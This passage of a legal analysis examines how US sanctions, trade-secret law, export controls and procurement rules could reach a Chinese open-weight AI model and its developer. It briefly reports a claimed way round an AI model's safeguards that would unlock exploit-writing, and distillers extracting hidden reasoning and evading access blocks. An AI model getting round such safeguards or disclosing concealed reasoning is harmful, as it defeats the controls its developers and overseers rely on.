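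American officials would most need to avoid justifying a ban by the content of K3's answers, such as propaganda, because that would invite strict scrutiny and they would probably lose. The European Union has more freedom to restrict media for their content. In March 2022, days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, it prohibited anyone from broadcasting the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik or helping to distribute them, including through internet providers, video platforms and apps. RT France challenged the ban, and the EU's General Court upheld it in *RT France v. Council* (July 2022). The court accepted that the outlets were spreading propaganda in support of the war. It found the restriction on free expression proportionate because it was temporary and left RT's staff free to do other work, such as research and interviews.

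### When a service to a blocked person is speech

The lawsuits over President Trump's 2025 sanctions on people connected with the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries people for war crimes and genocide, directly test whether the First Amendment limits IEEPA's ban on services. Trump ordered the sanctions because the ICC had investigated Americans and issued arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. His order included the standard ban on providing services to sanctioned people, and Americans who had given the ICC's prosecutors evidence or advice stopped doing so.

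On 18 July 2025, in *Smith v. Trump*, Judge Nancy Torresen of the District of Maine protected two human rights advocates from a prohibition that she held probably failed even intermediate scrutiny. The prohibition covered help with cases in Myanmar and Afghanistan, and the government had not explained how stopping that help would protect Americans or Israelis. Torresen contrasted it with earlier sanctions that courts had upheld because they only stopped money from reaching terrorist groups.

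Twelve days later, Furman went further in *Rona v. Trump*, a suit by two law professors. The government argued that the order did not regulate protected speech, but he found that whether the professors violated it depended on what they said. They could speak freely unless their words had the function or purpose of helping the listed prosecutor. That made the order content-based, and it failed strict scrutiny because it covered so much unrelated work.

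Furman relied on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court also applied strict scrutiny but ruled for the government. Congress had made it a crime to give terrorist groups expert advice, even about peaceful uses of international law, and the Court accepted findings that any help furthers such groups' violence. Furman found no comparable evidence about the ICC. The government would need such evidence about Moonshot, and it would be hard to show that every technical conversation with a Chinese software company furthers theft.

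The rulings would be most useful to an American who wants to talk to a designated developer. A researcher who explains a flaw in K3 to Moonshot's engineers is giving advice, much as the law professors were. An engineer who sends a working patch has a weaker claim, because the patch is meant to run as well as to inform. These cases give little help to a cloud company that rents out K3, since it isn't trying to tell Moonshot anything, and no help to anyone who wants to pay Moonshot.

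The government's arguments in *Rona* may matter more to people who only copy the file. The government told Furman that the Berman Amendment exempts material that is "widely circulated in a standardized format" but not "bespoke" work such as training. K3 is standardised and widely circulated, so users could cite that description against the government.

*Rona* ended with a final judgment for the professors on 18 August 2025 (Al-Mateen, Shuchart and Elsheikh, *Rona v. Trump*, 2025). *Smith* is still before the trial court. Torresen's court refused to dismiss it on 28 September 2026 and wrote that, on the plaintiffs' "reasonable interpretation", the order was also "incompatible" with IEEPA (ACLU, *Court Denies Trump Administration’s Bid to Dismiss Case Challenging ICC Sanctions*, 2026). The government filed its answer in October, and the parties submitted a status report on 17 November (ACLU,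 *Smith v. Trump*).

The broadest ruling came in a third case, brought by two advocacy groups. On 13 October 2026 Furman temporarily protected the groups but declined to declare the whole order unconstitutional, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US judge bars sanctions on human rights orgs for working with ICC*. On 23 November he made the protection permanent and widened it, according to Akram-Boshar's *Federal Judge Permanently Bars Trump From Penalizing Groups Working With the ICC* (2026). It now covers all Americans who share evidence with the ICC, according to Hurowitz's *Why a Case Against ICC Sanctions Is a Major Victory for Palestine* (2026). The government may challenge that breadth on appeal, because in *Trump v. CASA* (2025) the Supreme Court sharply limited injunctions that protect people outside a lawsuit.

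The Treasury can also avoid such rulings by licensing whoever sues. It gave Eric Iverson, an American prosecutor at the ICC, a licence to continue his work little more than a week after he sued in May 2025, and no judge ruled on his claim, according to Just Security's *New International Criminal Court Sanctions and the Threat to U.S. Democracy*. It could do the same for a university that sued over K3. The university would keep its model, but other users would still not know whether the Constitution protected theirs.

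## Sanctions for trade-secret theft and for distillation

In July 2026, officials most often cited theft as the reason for sanctioning Moonshot. Congress has already passed a law to punish foreigners who steal American trade secrets, the *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022* (PAIPA), which took effect on 5 January 2023. To use it against the maker of an open model, the government would have to show that distillation is theft of a trade secret. Even then, the sanctions would punish the company, and Americans would still have the model.

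### What the 2022 act authorises

PAIPA requires the President to send Congress an annual report naming foreign persons who have "knowingly engaged in, or benefitted from, significant theft of trade secrets" belonging to Americans. The theft must have happened after the act took effect and seriously threaten national security, foreign policy or the economy. The report must also name anyone who gave the theft significant support, companies those people own or control, and the chief executives and directors of the companies involved.

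The act does not define "significant theft". Its definition of a trade secret comes from the criminal code and covers almost any information that is valuable because other people don't know it, as long as the owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. A person acts "knowingly" even if they didn't know but should have. Because the act also covers people who knowingly "benefitted from" a theft, it could reach people who took no part in it. If the government established that Moonshot built K3 with stolen secrets, a cloud company in Singapore that made money from K3 might have benefited from a theft it should have known about. The President could not list an American host for doing the same, because the act covers only foreigners.

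The President must impose at least five of twelve penalties on a company named in the report. Blocking is one of the twelve, but it is compulsory only for named individuals. The President could instead punish a developer with an Entity List entry, a ban on federal purchases, a ban on investment, visa refusals for its officers and the loss of export-credit support, and most Americans who use its models would notice nothing. Other penalties include limits on bank loans and a ban on bank transfers. The President can also waive the penalties in the national interest. The act expires in January 2030.

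PAIPA does not allow sanctions on "the importation of goods". It defines a good as any article, material or manufactured product, but excludes technical data. This exception probably would not protect someone who downloads K3, even if they argued that a weight file is a manufactured product. In *ClearCorrect v. International Trade Commission* (2015), a federal appeals court held that "articles" in a trade statute means material things, so digital models of teeth sent over the internet from Pakistan to Texas were not articles. A blocked AI company could presumably still ship servers to Americans, but it is unclear whether the exception would apply if the weights were already on the servers' disks.

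*ClearCorrect* also weakens the suggestion in Just Security's article on regulating Chinese models that AI companies complain to the International Trade Commission. Under that decision, the commission can exclude only physical articles, and people download K3.

### Whether the act carries the exemption for information

PAIPA lets the President block a company's property "pursuant to" IEEPA and use "all authorities provided under sections 203 and 205" of that statute. Section 203, codified at 50 U.S.C. 1702, contains both the blocking clause and the Berman Amendment, which limits the authority the section grants. That limit also applies when the President uses the authority under PAIPA, so if weights are exempt information under IEEPA, they are exempt from blocking under PAIPA too.

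A sanctions-law commentary on the *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022*, written in August 2023 before the government had used the act, reaches the same conclusion. It calls the blocking provision a straightforward IEEPA prohibition "to which standard IEEPA exemptions apply". OFAC has read a similar statute this way, the Countering America's Adversaries Through Sanctions Act of 2017, which is also separate from IEEPA. According to a commentary on *OFAC Russia related General License 42*, OFAC confirmed that IEEPA's travel exemption applies to entities sanctioned under one section of the 2017 act.

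PAIPA's exception for goods excludes technical data, which means only that PAIPA itself does not protect such data. IEEPA may still protect it. The government could reply that Congress wrote the exclusion because it wanted the President to be able to sanction imports of technical data, but a court would expect much plainer words before it concluded that Congress had partly repealed the Berman Amendment.

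It is less clear whether the Berman Amendment limits some of PAIPA's other penalties. The bans on foreign-exchange dealings, bank transfers and investment do not mention IEEPA, and the President may impose them under his own regulations. The government could argue that PAIPA grants these powers directly, so the Amendment does not apply. This would not affect a university, which pays Moonshot nothing, but it could affect a large host that hoped to keep paying licence fees for K3 by relying on *Kalantari*, the ruling on finished Iranian films. Even if the fees were exempt from blocking, a separate ban on bank transfers might stop them. The host would answer that the government still needs IEEPA's powers to enforce that ban. No court is known to have considered the point.

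### The designations of October 2026

The government first used PAIPA on 24 February 2026, against a Russian, Sergey Zelenyuk, and two companies that brokered trade secrets stolen from an American firm, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026). On 19 October the government used the act in a case about AI.

That case began with Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer at Google. Between May 2022 and April 2023, he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material about Google's AI infrastructure to a personal cloud account. He secretly worked with two Chinese technology companies, one of which he had founded, and told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets*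 (2026). He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. A judge threw out the espionage convictions in August, finding too little evidence that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Over Google Trade-Secret Theft* (2026) reported. The judge sentenced him to 12 months in prison, and the Justice Department is appealing the ruling on the espionage counts, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). The ruling did not prevent sanctions, because PAIPA requires theft but not intent to help a foreign state.

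The State Department sanctioned five targets. One was Ding's company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, which the department said had engaged in the theft or benefited from it. Another was MiraclePlus, a Beijing investment firm and start-up programme that had given Zhisuan seed money in return for a stake. The other three were two funds that MiraclePlus manages and a company that one of the funds owns, according to IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026). The department listed MiraclePlus for financing the company that had the files, and did not accuse MiraclePlus of taking any itself.

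Investors in Chinese AI laboratories have reason to worry about PAIPA. Listing Moonshot would not block its shareholders under OFAC's ownership rule, but under PAIPA the government could list foreign investors separately if it decided that their money had significantly supported a theft.

OFAC imposed five penalties on the entities, the minimum the act requires. It blocked their property, banned foreign-exchange transactions and bank transfers in which they have an interest, barred Americans from buying significant amounts of their shares or debt, and capped loans from American banks at 10 million dollars a year. Most of these penalties are redundant, since a company whose property is blocked can hardly borrow from an American bank. OFAC put the entities on its Non-SDN Menu-Based Sanctions List instead of the better-known list of Specially Designated Nationals (SDNs), so a platform that checked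 its users only against the SDN list would miss them.

OFAC issued two general licences the same day. General License 1 is titled "Transactions Authorized Pursuant to the Cyber-Related Sanctions Regulations", which indicates that it extends the cyber programme's permissions to PAIPA. OFAC's page *Sanctions Related to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* also lists PAIPA among that programme's legal authorities. If OFAC ever used PAIPA against a model developer, the cyber rules would therefore be a good guide to what Americans could still do. General License 2 gives people until 19 January 2027 to wind down their dealings with MiraclePlus and its related entities. It does not cover Ding's company, Zhisuan, so Americans had to stop dealing with it at once.

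China's Ministry of Commerce objected the next day. It called the sanctions "egregious", promised unspecified "necessary measures", and said China's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen secrets. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reported that the ministry also asked the United States to honour what the two countries' leaders had agreed and to use their dialogue on AI.

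The case offers little support for sanctioning open weights. It involved files that an employee had copied from Google's network, and a jury had already found that he stole them. Neither the charges nor the sanctions concerned a published model. The government designated companies and did not require any American to delete anything.

### Whether distillation is theft of a trade secret

An accusation of distillation is much harder to fit into PAIPA, because American AI companies sell their models' answers. Anyone with an account can ask Claude or GPT a question about tax law, and the answer is not secret. The companies keep their weights secret, but distillation does not copy them. The distiller's model has different weights that produce somewhat similar behaviour.

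The government's better argument is that a very large collection of answers can be a secret even though the individual answers are not. It could cite *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), decided by the federal appeals court in Atlanta. Compulife let the public look up life-insurance quotes on a website, and a competitor used a bot to collect more than 43 million of them. The court held that this might be misappropriation of a trade secret, because being entitled to look up a few quotes doesn't necessarily entitle someone to take so many.

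Like the bot in Compulife, distillers collect answers on a scale that no ordinary customer would need. But the bot copied a large part of an existing database. A language model has no stored list of answers, and the distiller wants its general ability to reason or write code. To find theft, a court would have to treat that ability as a secret that someone can take by watching the model work. Trade-secret law usually doesn't treat such observation as theft, because it allows reverse engineering, which means studying a product to find out how it was made or how it works.

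The case for trade-secret theft is stronger when a distiller extracts hidden reasoning. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and some companies show customers only a summary of those steps. If a distiller tricks the model into revealing the full text, that text could well be a trade secret, because the owner tried to conceal it and never sold it. The government would still have to show that the amount taken was significant and that the theft posed the kind of threat the act requires.

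AI companies' terms of service commonly forbid customers to train competing models on their models' answers. Breaking these terms is a breach of contract, which is not normally theft. In *Aqua Connect v. Code Rebel* (2012), a federal judge in California rejected a trade-secret claim against a company that had reverse engineered a program in breach of its licence. The licence might support a claim for breach of contract, but it did not make reverse engineering an improper way to learn a secret. The judge was applying California law, and another court might disagree, but the distinction is sensible because without it a company could turn almost any conduct into theft by forbidding it in a contract.

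Fraud supports a claim of theft more strongly than a breach of terms does. The federal crime of trade-secret theft includes obtaining a secret by "fraud, artifice, or deception". PAIPA does not define theft, so a court might well borrow this meaning. A company that opened thousands of accounts under false names, after the owner had barred it from the service, would have obtained the model's answers by deception. But if the answers were not secret to begin with, the company may have committed fraud without stealing a trade secret.

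A judge reviewing a designation of Moonshot would probably defer to the government on the facts, such as how many accounts the company used. But since *Loper Bright*, judges decide for themselves what a statute means, including whether a model's answers can be a trade secret.

The Treasury could avoid this question by using Executive Order 13694, the cyber-sanctions order under which it first listed Tornado Cash. Since a January 2025 amendment, the order has covered cyber-enabled misappropriation of intellectual property and proprietary information, a broader category than trade secrets. A designation under the order would be easier to defend than one under PAIPA, but it would reach no further into published weights, because the order also rests on IEEPA.

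### What the security agencies have made public

The National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI made the fullest official accusation in September 2026. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies said the six companies had extracted "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests" from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. The advisory also lists which American models each company targeted, as Stan (2026) reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

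The agencies said the companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. The companies sent requests through cloud providers, resellers that hide who is asking, and grey-market proxies known as "transfer stations". When one route was blocked, their software switched to another. According to the agencies, they also extracted models' chains of thought and checked the quality of the answers, in case the American company was deliberately returning bad ones.

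If this is accurate, it is good evidence of deception, and the chain-of-thought extraction comes closest to theft of a secret. But the agencies accepted that distillation itself is "a legitimate and useful technique". In their summary, they described the conduct as a breach of terms of use and the material as "proprietary functionalities and capabilities", a phrase that does not appear in PAIPA. They were warning American companies and recommending defences, so they did not need to show that anyone had stolen a trade secret.

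They also claimed that distillation was the core of the Chinese companies' strategy and "not merely a supplement". The figures in the summary don't establish this. They are totals for six companies over nearly two years, and billions of tokens would be a small part of the trillions used to train a large model. But a small amount of good material can matter a great deal late in training, when a model learns to reason through problems. That would fit the narrower accusation that Moonshot refined an existing model with Fable's answers.

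In the summary, the agencies connected DeepSeek's campaigns to its R1 and V3 models and Alibaba's to its Qwen family. They said that Moonshot, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had "also engaged" in malicious distillation, but did not connect any of the four to a particular model. This gives some general support to Kratsios's July claim, but it does not show that Moonshot used Fable to build K3.

The advisory could still have legal consequences. A foreign company that hosts these models or invests in their developers would now find it harder to deny that it should have known of the accusation. Designating all six companies would affect far more American users than designating Moonshot alone, because the six make many of the leading open models. Z.ai, for example, developed the model that Hugging Face used to investigate the July attack on its systems.

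### The two bills on model extraction

Members of Congress have proposed making distillation itself a ground for sanctions. Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar, both Michigan Republicans, introduced the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* on 15 April. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version 43–0 a week later, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). The next day, the White House published a memorandum by Kratsios on foreign distillation of American models, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. In June, Huizenga offered the text again as an *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), in effect trying to attach it to a larger bill.

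Republican Senators Bill Hagerty and Tim Scott and Democratic Senators Andy Kim and Catherine Cortez Masto introduced the *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026*, or BLADE Act. Neither bill is known to have become law by early December 2026.

Both bills avoid the dispute over trade secrets by using the term "model extraction attack". They define this as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to train or improve another model, by someone who gets around access controls, uses fraudulent credentials, or violates terms of service that specifically forbid such training. A company that opened an account under its own name, paid its bills and trained a model on the answers would meet this definition if the terms specifically forbade it. By rewriting its terms of service, an American AI company could therefore change what conduct exposes a foreigner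 to sanctions.

Officials could infer the purpose of the queries from their volume and pattern, the use of coordinated accounts, or how closely their timing matched another model's development. The last factor would make the dispute over K3's release date legally relevant. The bills protect only closed models, so they would not cover distillation of an American open-weight model.

The Commerce Department would have 180 days to identify the attackers and the people who sell them fraudulent accounts, and would then publish a list of the attackers. The bills differ on the consequences. In the House amendment, a committee of agencies would vote on whether to add attackers to the Entity List, but only if Commerce identified them after its first assessment. The President "may" block their property, including for earlier attacks. Under BLADE, Commerce "shall" add them to the Entity List and the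 President "shall" block their property, unless he certifies to Congress that a waiver is in the national interest.

FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the House bill, argues that distillation lets Chinese companies get around American controls on AI chips by copying what US closed models can do instead of training their own. This is a reasonable argument for deterring distillation, but BLADE's compulsory blocking is harder to defend because the bill covers attackers from any foreign country. If Commerce identified a Paris start-up or Toronto researcher that had trained a small model on Claude's answers in breach of Anthropic's terms, the President would have to block their property or report to Congress on why he had not.

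Both bills would block the attacker's "property and interests in property" but would not directly restrict models made by distillation. Such a model would therefore be covered only if the attacker has a property interest in it. Whether Moonshot has such an interest in an American's copy of K3 remains an open question. Neither bill mentions informational materials or makes any provision for open weights. Both would impose the blocking "pursuant to" IEEPA, as PAIPA does, so the blocking would be subject to the Berman Amendment.

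Congress could expressly set the Berman Amendment aside if it wanted these sanctions to reach published weights. In 2023, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a similar measure, a bill prompted by TikTok that would have removed sensitive personal data from the amendment's exemption. The two distillation bills contain no such provision for model weights.

BLADE could nevertheless take K3 off most large American platforms, because they need agreements with Moonshot to offer it. If the bill became law and Commerce identified Moonshot as an attacker, the President would have to block the company unless he issued a waiver.

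## Export controls, technology supply-chain rules and procurement bans

The distillation bills rely on the Entity List as well as blocking. The Commerce Department runs the list under its export-control powers instead of IEEPA. Commerce can also restrict foreign technology that it considers a security risk, and federal agencies can refuse to buy it. In October 2026 the government announced that it had used that procurement power against DeepSeek, several of whose models anyone can download.

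### Export controls and published files

The EAR govern what people send out of the United States, or onward from one foreign country to another. An export can be a shipment of chips, an emailed file, or a conversation inside the United States in which an engineer explains controlled technology to a foreign colleague, which the rules call a "deemed export". The rules are based on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), part of govinfo's *Title 50—War and National Defense*. It requires the President to apply the controls whether an item leaves under a purchase order or by "voluntary decision", so giving a file away does not exempt it.

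None of this restricts imports, so the EAR do not stop an American from downloading K3 from Moonshot. They could apply if that American later sent a copy abroad or posted a derivative where foreigners could get it.

In most cases 15 CFR 734.7 would then protect the American. Unclassified software or technology is "published", and no longer subject to the EAR, once someone has made it available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". The rule's examples include public libraries, open conferences and websites that anyone can visit. The rule applies regardless of who wrote the software. DeepSeek's R1, which anyone may copy under the MIT licence, clearly qualifies. K3 probably does too, because the separate agreement that Moonshot requires limits large companies' business use of the model but doesn't stop people from passing the file on. A model sent only to approved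 applicants who had promised not to share it would not count as published.

Commerce wrote the exclusion and could narrow it. It already controls some published encryption software, and since 2020 it has also controlled files posted online that a machine can use directly to make the frame or receiver of a gun. The rule on gun files would be a useful model for the government because it singles out public files based on what a machine can do with them. A similar rule for weights could require Americans to get a licence before posting a derivative of K3. It would not stop them from downloading the original or remove any copy from a server in China.

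Commerce would also have to deal with the Berman Amendment. Section 4813(b) of ECRA, the statute behind the EAR, bars Commerce from using ECRA to control the export of anything that IEEPA's list of exemptions protects, including informational materials. The Harvard Law Review essay describes the amendment as a limit that IEEPA has and the EAR lack, which is true of the regulations but not of the statute. The section's only exception concerns humanitarian donations, a different item on the list. If weights are informational materials, Commerce faces much the same obstacle as the Treasury. Commerce has a better way around it, however, because it could argue that a model that helps people build biological weapons falls under the amendment's exception for exports controlled to stop the spread of weapons.

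The January 2025 rule on the weights of advanced closed models did not cover open models, and it exempted any closed model weaker than the best open one. Stopping an American company from exporting a model would achieve little if foreigners could download a better one. ECRA similarly requires a process for assessing whether a comparable foreign item is available in quantities that would make a control ineffective. The Harvard essay treats the rule as rescinded, while the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a policy of not enforcing it. Whether the rule was rescinded or is just not enforced could matter to a company with a powerful closed model, but not to someone with a copy of K3.

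Kratsios's allegation that Moonshot obtained restricted Nvidia chips suggests another way to use the export rules. The EAR forbid people to buy, use, store or service an item they know was exported illegally. If the allegation is true, that rule would cover the servers on which Moonshot trained K3, but the weights are a different item. Commerce claims control over some foreign products made with American technology, but the exclusion for published software applies to those as well. Good evidence about the chips could therefore justify punishing Moonshot or its suppliers without making the published weights contraband.

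### What an Entity List entry would change

If Commerce adds a company to the Entity List, others need a licence to send it American goods, software or technology, and Commerce will probably refuse. Listing does not freeze the company's property or prohibit Americans from paying it or using its products. If DeepSeek were on the list, an American could still download R1 and buy access to DeepSeek's API.

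After the Commerce Department added the Chinese phone maker Huawei to its Entity List in 2019, Google stopped supplying its own apps and services for new Huawei phones. Huawei could still build phones on the open-source version of Android, because Google had published that code. Export controls are even less of an obstacle when an American downloads code that Huawei has published, because the American sends Huawei nothing.

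A listing might not stop a developer from using American computers. According to Mayer Brown, Commerce advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting a foreigner use software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests its sponsors doubted that Commerce already had it. Under the earlier advice, an American cloud company could rent computing time to a listed developer, and Hugging Face could keep the developer's page running. If OFAC designated the developer, both companies would be providing services to a blocked person.

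The engineer who wants to fix a bug in a Chinese model would also be in a better position under export controls. Emailing unpublished code to a listed developer may be an export that needs a licence, but the engineer can avoid this by publishing the fix.

The DeepSeek listing that the administration held back in June 2026 had been pending since the previous year, as had listings for the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies, according to a Reuters report published by Malay Mail, *DeepSeek, CXMT among Chinese firms awaiting US Entity List action*. One source said that at least 75 Chinese entities in advanced chips, chipmaking equipment and AI modelling had gone through the committee. Several sources said that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official responsible for export controls, had avoided listing Chinese parties since late 2025.

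The delay was part of a wider slowdown in listings. Commerce added nobody to the Entity List between October 2025 and 26 June 2026, according to CSIS's *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026). From 2018 to 2024, it had made additions every 35 days on average. By early December 2026, there were no reports that Commerce had published DeepSeek's listing. If it does, the listing will mainly affect DeepSeek's future models, since a developer that cannot buy American chips may build weaker ones. It will not change the legality of the copies of R1 that Americans already have.

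### The order that switched off Fable and Mythos

Commerce went much further in June 2026 against two closed American models. On 12 June Lutnick signed a letter requiring Anthropic to get a licence before exporting Fable 5 or Mythos 5 or giving any foreign national access to them. According to public reports cited by Mayer Brown, a US company had told officials about a way round the models' safeguards that could have given users access to their full ability to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic said it had seen only a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read and fix some code, and that the flaws found were minor and already public.

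The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees as well as customers. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone the same day. British government researchers testing the models also lost access, as reported in The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5. Four days later Commerce wrote in a letter that a licence was "no longer required" for either model (quoted in Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). According to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026), Anthropic had restored worldwide access to Fable by 1 July. Moonshot's Randy Xia later gave 1 July as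 Fable's release date when he ridiculed the distillation charge, but customers had been using Fable before the order of 12 June.

The letter cited as legal grounds ECRA's power to impose interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and an EAR provision on exports that might end up with military-intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The EAR provision was a strange basis for an order covering every foreigner, including Canadians. Mayer Brown calls such a requirement unprecedented.

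The larger difficulty was that Anthropic's customers never receive the model. They send prompts and get text back, while the weights stay on servers Anthropic controls. Commerce had to treat that access as a release of technology, despite its earlier advice on remote software. The Harvard essay notes that the deemed-export rule does not cover object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, although a determined engineer can reconstruct something like the source code from it. It is hard to see why a few answers from a model should count as a release of technology if handing over a complete program in object code does not.

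#### The Legion lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued on 23 June in the federal court in Washington. It had built its product on Fable, and some of its programmers are Canadians working in Canada. The company called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", asked the court to set the order aside, and said it would seek an injunction in the meantime.

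According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion argues in its complaint that the order exceeded both ECRA and IEEPA. Commerce did not rely on IEEPA for the order, but ECRA incorporates IEEPA's exemptions, so Legion could still argue that Fable and its answers are exempt as informational materials.

The argument is easier to make for the model's answers, which are mostly text that people read, than for the model itself. Even for the answers, Legion would have to persuade the judge not to apply OFAC's "fully created" rule under ECRA.

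No ruling in the case was publicly known by early December 2026. Commerce withdrew the requirement a week after Legion sued, so an injunction would have nothing left to stop, and a judge might well dismiss the suit as moot. Legion could answer that Commerce might send the same letter again. Judge Pitman reasoned similarly about Tornado Cash after the Treasury took it off the sanctions list.

#### What the order means for open models

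Lutnick's letter worked within hours because one company ran both models on its own servers and obeyed before any court had reviewed the legal theory. A letter about K3 could not have the same effect, because Moonshot no longer controls the copies and letters to American hosts would not affect foreign ones. Each host could also cite the exclusion for published software, which Anthropic could not use because it has never published Fable's weights.

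The order is more relevant to an American developer that has not yet released its weights. Commerce could send that developer a similar letter before release, and the developer could not assume that the exclusion would protect files nobody outside the company had seen. It could still argue that the letter was a prior restraint on speech, but the release would have to wait while that argument was resolved.

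The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested, according to the Harvard essay, that some of a model's answers might be controlled technology if they contain information necessary to develop a controlled item. An American company that runs K3 for foreign customers could then be exporting technology whenever it sent them such an answer, even though the weights are public. An answer that only repeats published information would be outside the EAR. The theory would apply equally to American models, so it is not a reason to restrict K3 in particular.

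### Supply-chain rules

Export controls restrict technology leaving the United States. To restrict technology coming in, the Commerce Department can use Executive Order 13873, which President Trump signed in May 2019. The order lets Commerce prohibit Americans from acquiring, importing, installing or using information technology that poses an unacceptable risk to national security and was designed, made or supplied by a company under a foreign adversary's control or jurisdiction. Commerce's rules count China as a foreign adversary and list AI among the technologies they cover. The order fits Senator Cotton's concern about backdoors well, because Commerce must show a security risk but need not prove theft.

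But the order rests on IEEPA, so it applies only to transactions involving property in which a foreigner has an interest, and the Berman Amendment limits it. Trump's 2020 orders against TikTok and WeChat relied on the emergency he had declared in this order, so the TikTok rulings on the amendment's ban on regulating information "indirectly" concerned the same power. To use the order to forbid American companies to host K3, Commerce would have to distinguish those cases and show that Moonshot still had an interest in the hosts' copies.

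#### Kaspersky

Commerce first made full use of the order against a named company in June 2024, when it banned the antivirus software of the Russian company Kaspersky. Antivirus software can read nearly every file on a computer, and Russian law could require Kaspersky to help the Russian government. Kaspersky had to stop new sales in the United States on 20 July and stop sending updates to existing customers on 29 September. Commerce also barred others from reselling the software or building it into their own products.

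Commerce did not punish people who kept using copies they already had, but warned them that they did so at their own risk. It did not need to do more, because antivirus software soon becomes useless without updates on new viruses. Kaspersky also still had considerable control over its customers' machines. That September, many Americans found that their Kaspersky program had replaced itself with another company's product.

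A similar ban on Moonshot would be less effective, because K3 runs without updates and existing copies would work as well as they did before the ban. The prohibition on building the software into other products would have more effect, since it could reach companies such as Cursor that build on Kimi models. Those companies could argue that Moonshot has no interest in the software they use, because they downloaded a free file and may have had no dealings with Moonshot. Kaspersky's resellers could not argue this, because Kaspersky sold licences and supplied updates, and so plainly had an interest in its software.

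Commerce also left some of Kaspersky's services out of the ban, including purely informational or educational training and threat reports. That is consistent with the Berman Amendment, but it offers little help in deciding how to treat model weights, because Commerce was distinguishing reports that people read from software that runs on their machines.

The day after the government used a supply-chain rule against Kaspersky's software, OFAC imposed blocking sanctions on twelve of the company's executives but not on the company itself.

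#### Open-source software in cars

In January 2025 Commerce used the same powers for a whole class of products. Its connected-vehicle rule bars manufacturers from selling new passenger cars in the United States if Chinese or Russian companies supplied the software that connects the cars to networks or drives them automatically. The software ban starts with model year 2027, and manufacturers must declare that they comply.

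The rule exempts open-source software, defined as software whose "human-readable source code is available in its entirety" for anyone to study, change and pass on. The exemption ends if someone modifies the software for proprietary purposes and does not share the result. A carmaker can therefore use an open-source program that Chinese engineers helped write, but not a proprietary version that a Chinese supplier has developed from it and not shared.

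Open weights fit this definition poorly because they are not human-readable source code, and publishing them does not reveal the data or all the methods that produced them. A carmaker that put a Chinese open-weight model in its automated driving system would be unwise to rely on the exemption. Even if the original model qualified, a version that a Chinese supplier fine-tuned and kept private would not.

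The exemption shows that Commerce can regulate a product without banning all public code from the country concerned. It could write a similar rule for K3 in power stations or hospital equipment without restricting the model file itself. Such a rule would be easier to defend under the Berman Amendment than a ban on hosting, because people could still download, study and share the model, so the rule would have little effect on the flow of information. It would still need a foreign interest in property, which the connected-vehicle rule includes in its definition of the software it covers.

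No final supply-chain rule on AI models had come to light by early December 2026, only the blocked drafts that Axios reported in July.

### The government as a buyer

A government has a much easier task if it only wants to keep a model off its own computers. It does not have to claim that Moonshot or DeepSeek owns anything in America, because it is only deciding what to buy and install. The Berman Amendment limits the President's authority under IEEPA, which a purchasing rule does not use. Private companies and individuals can still use the model, so the rule burdens speech much less.

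The main statute is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Mayer Brown (2025) traces it to a 2017 directive in which the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) told agencies to stop using Kaspersky's software. Congress then passed its own ban, and Kaspersky sued, calling the ban an unconstitutional punishment by Congress. In 2018 the federal appeals court in Washington rejected the claim because protecting federal networks was a legitimate aim and losing one customer, even a very large one, was not punishment. The Act created a council of agencies that investigates suppliers and recommends which to exclude from new purchases or remove from existing systems.

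#### The DeepSeek order

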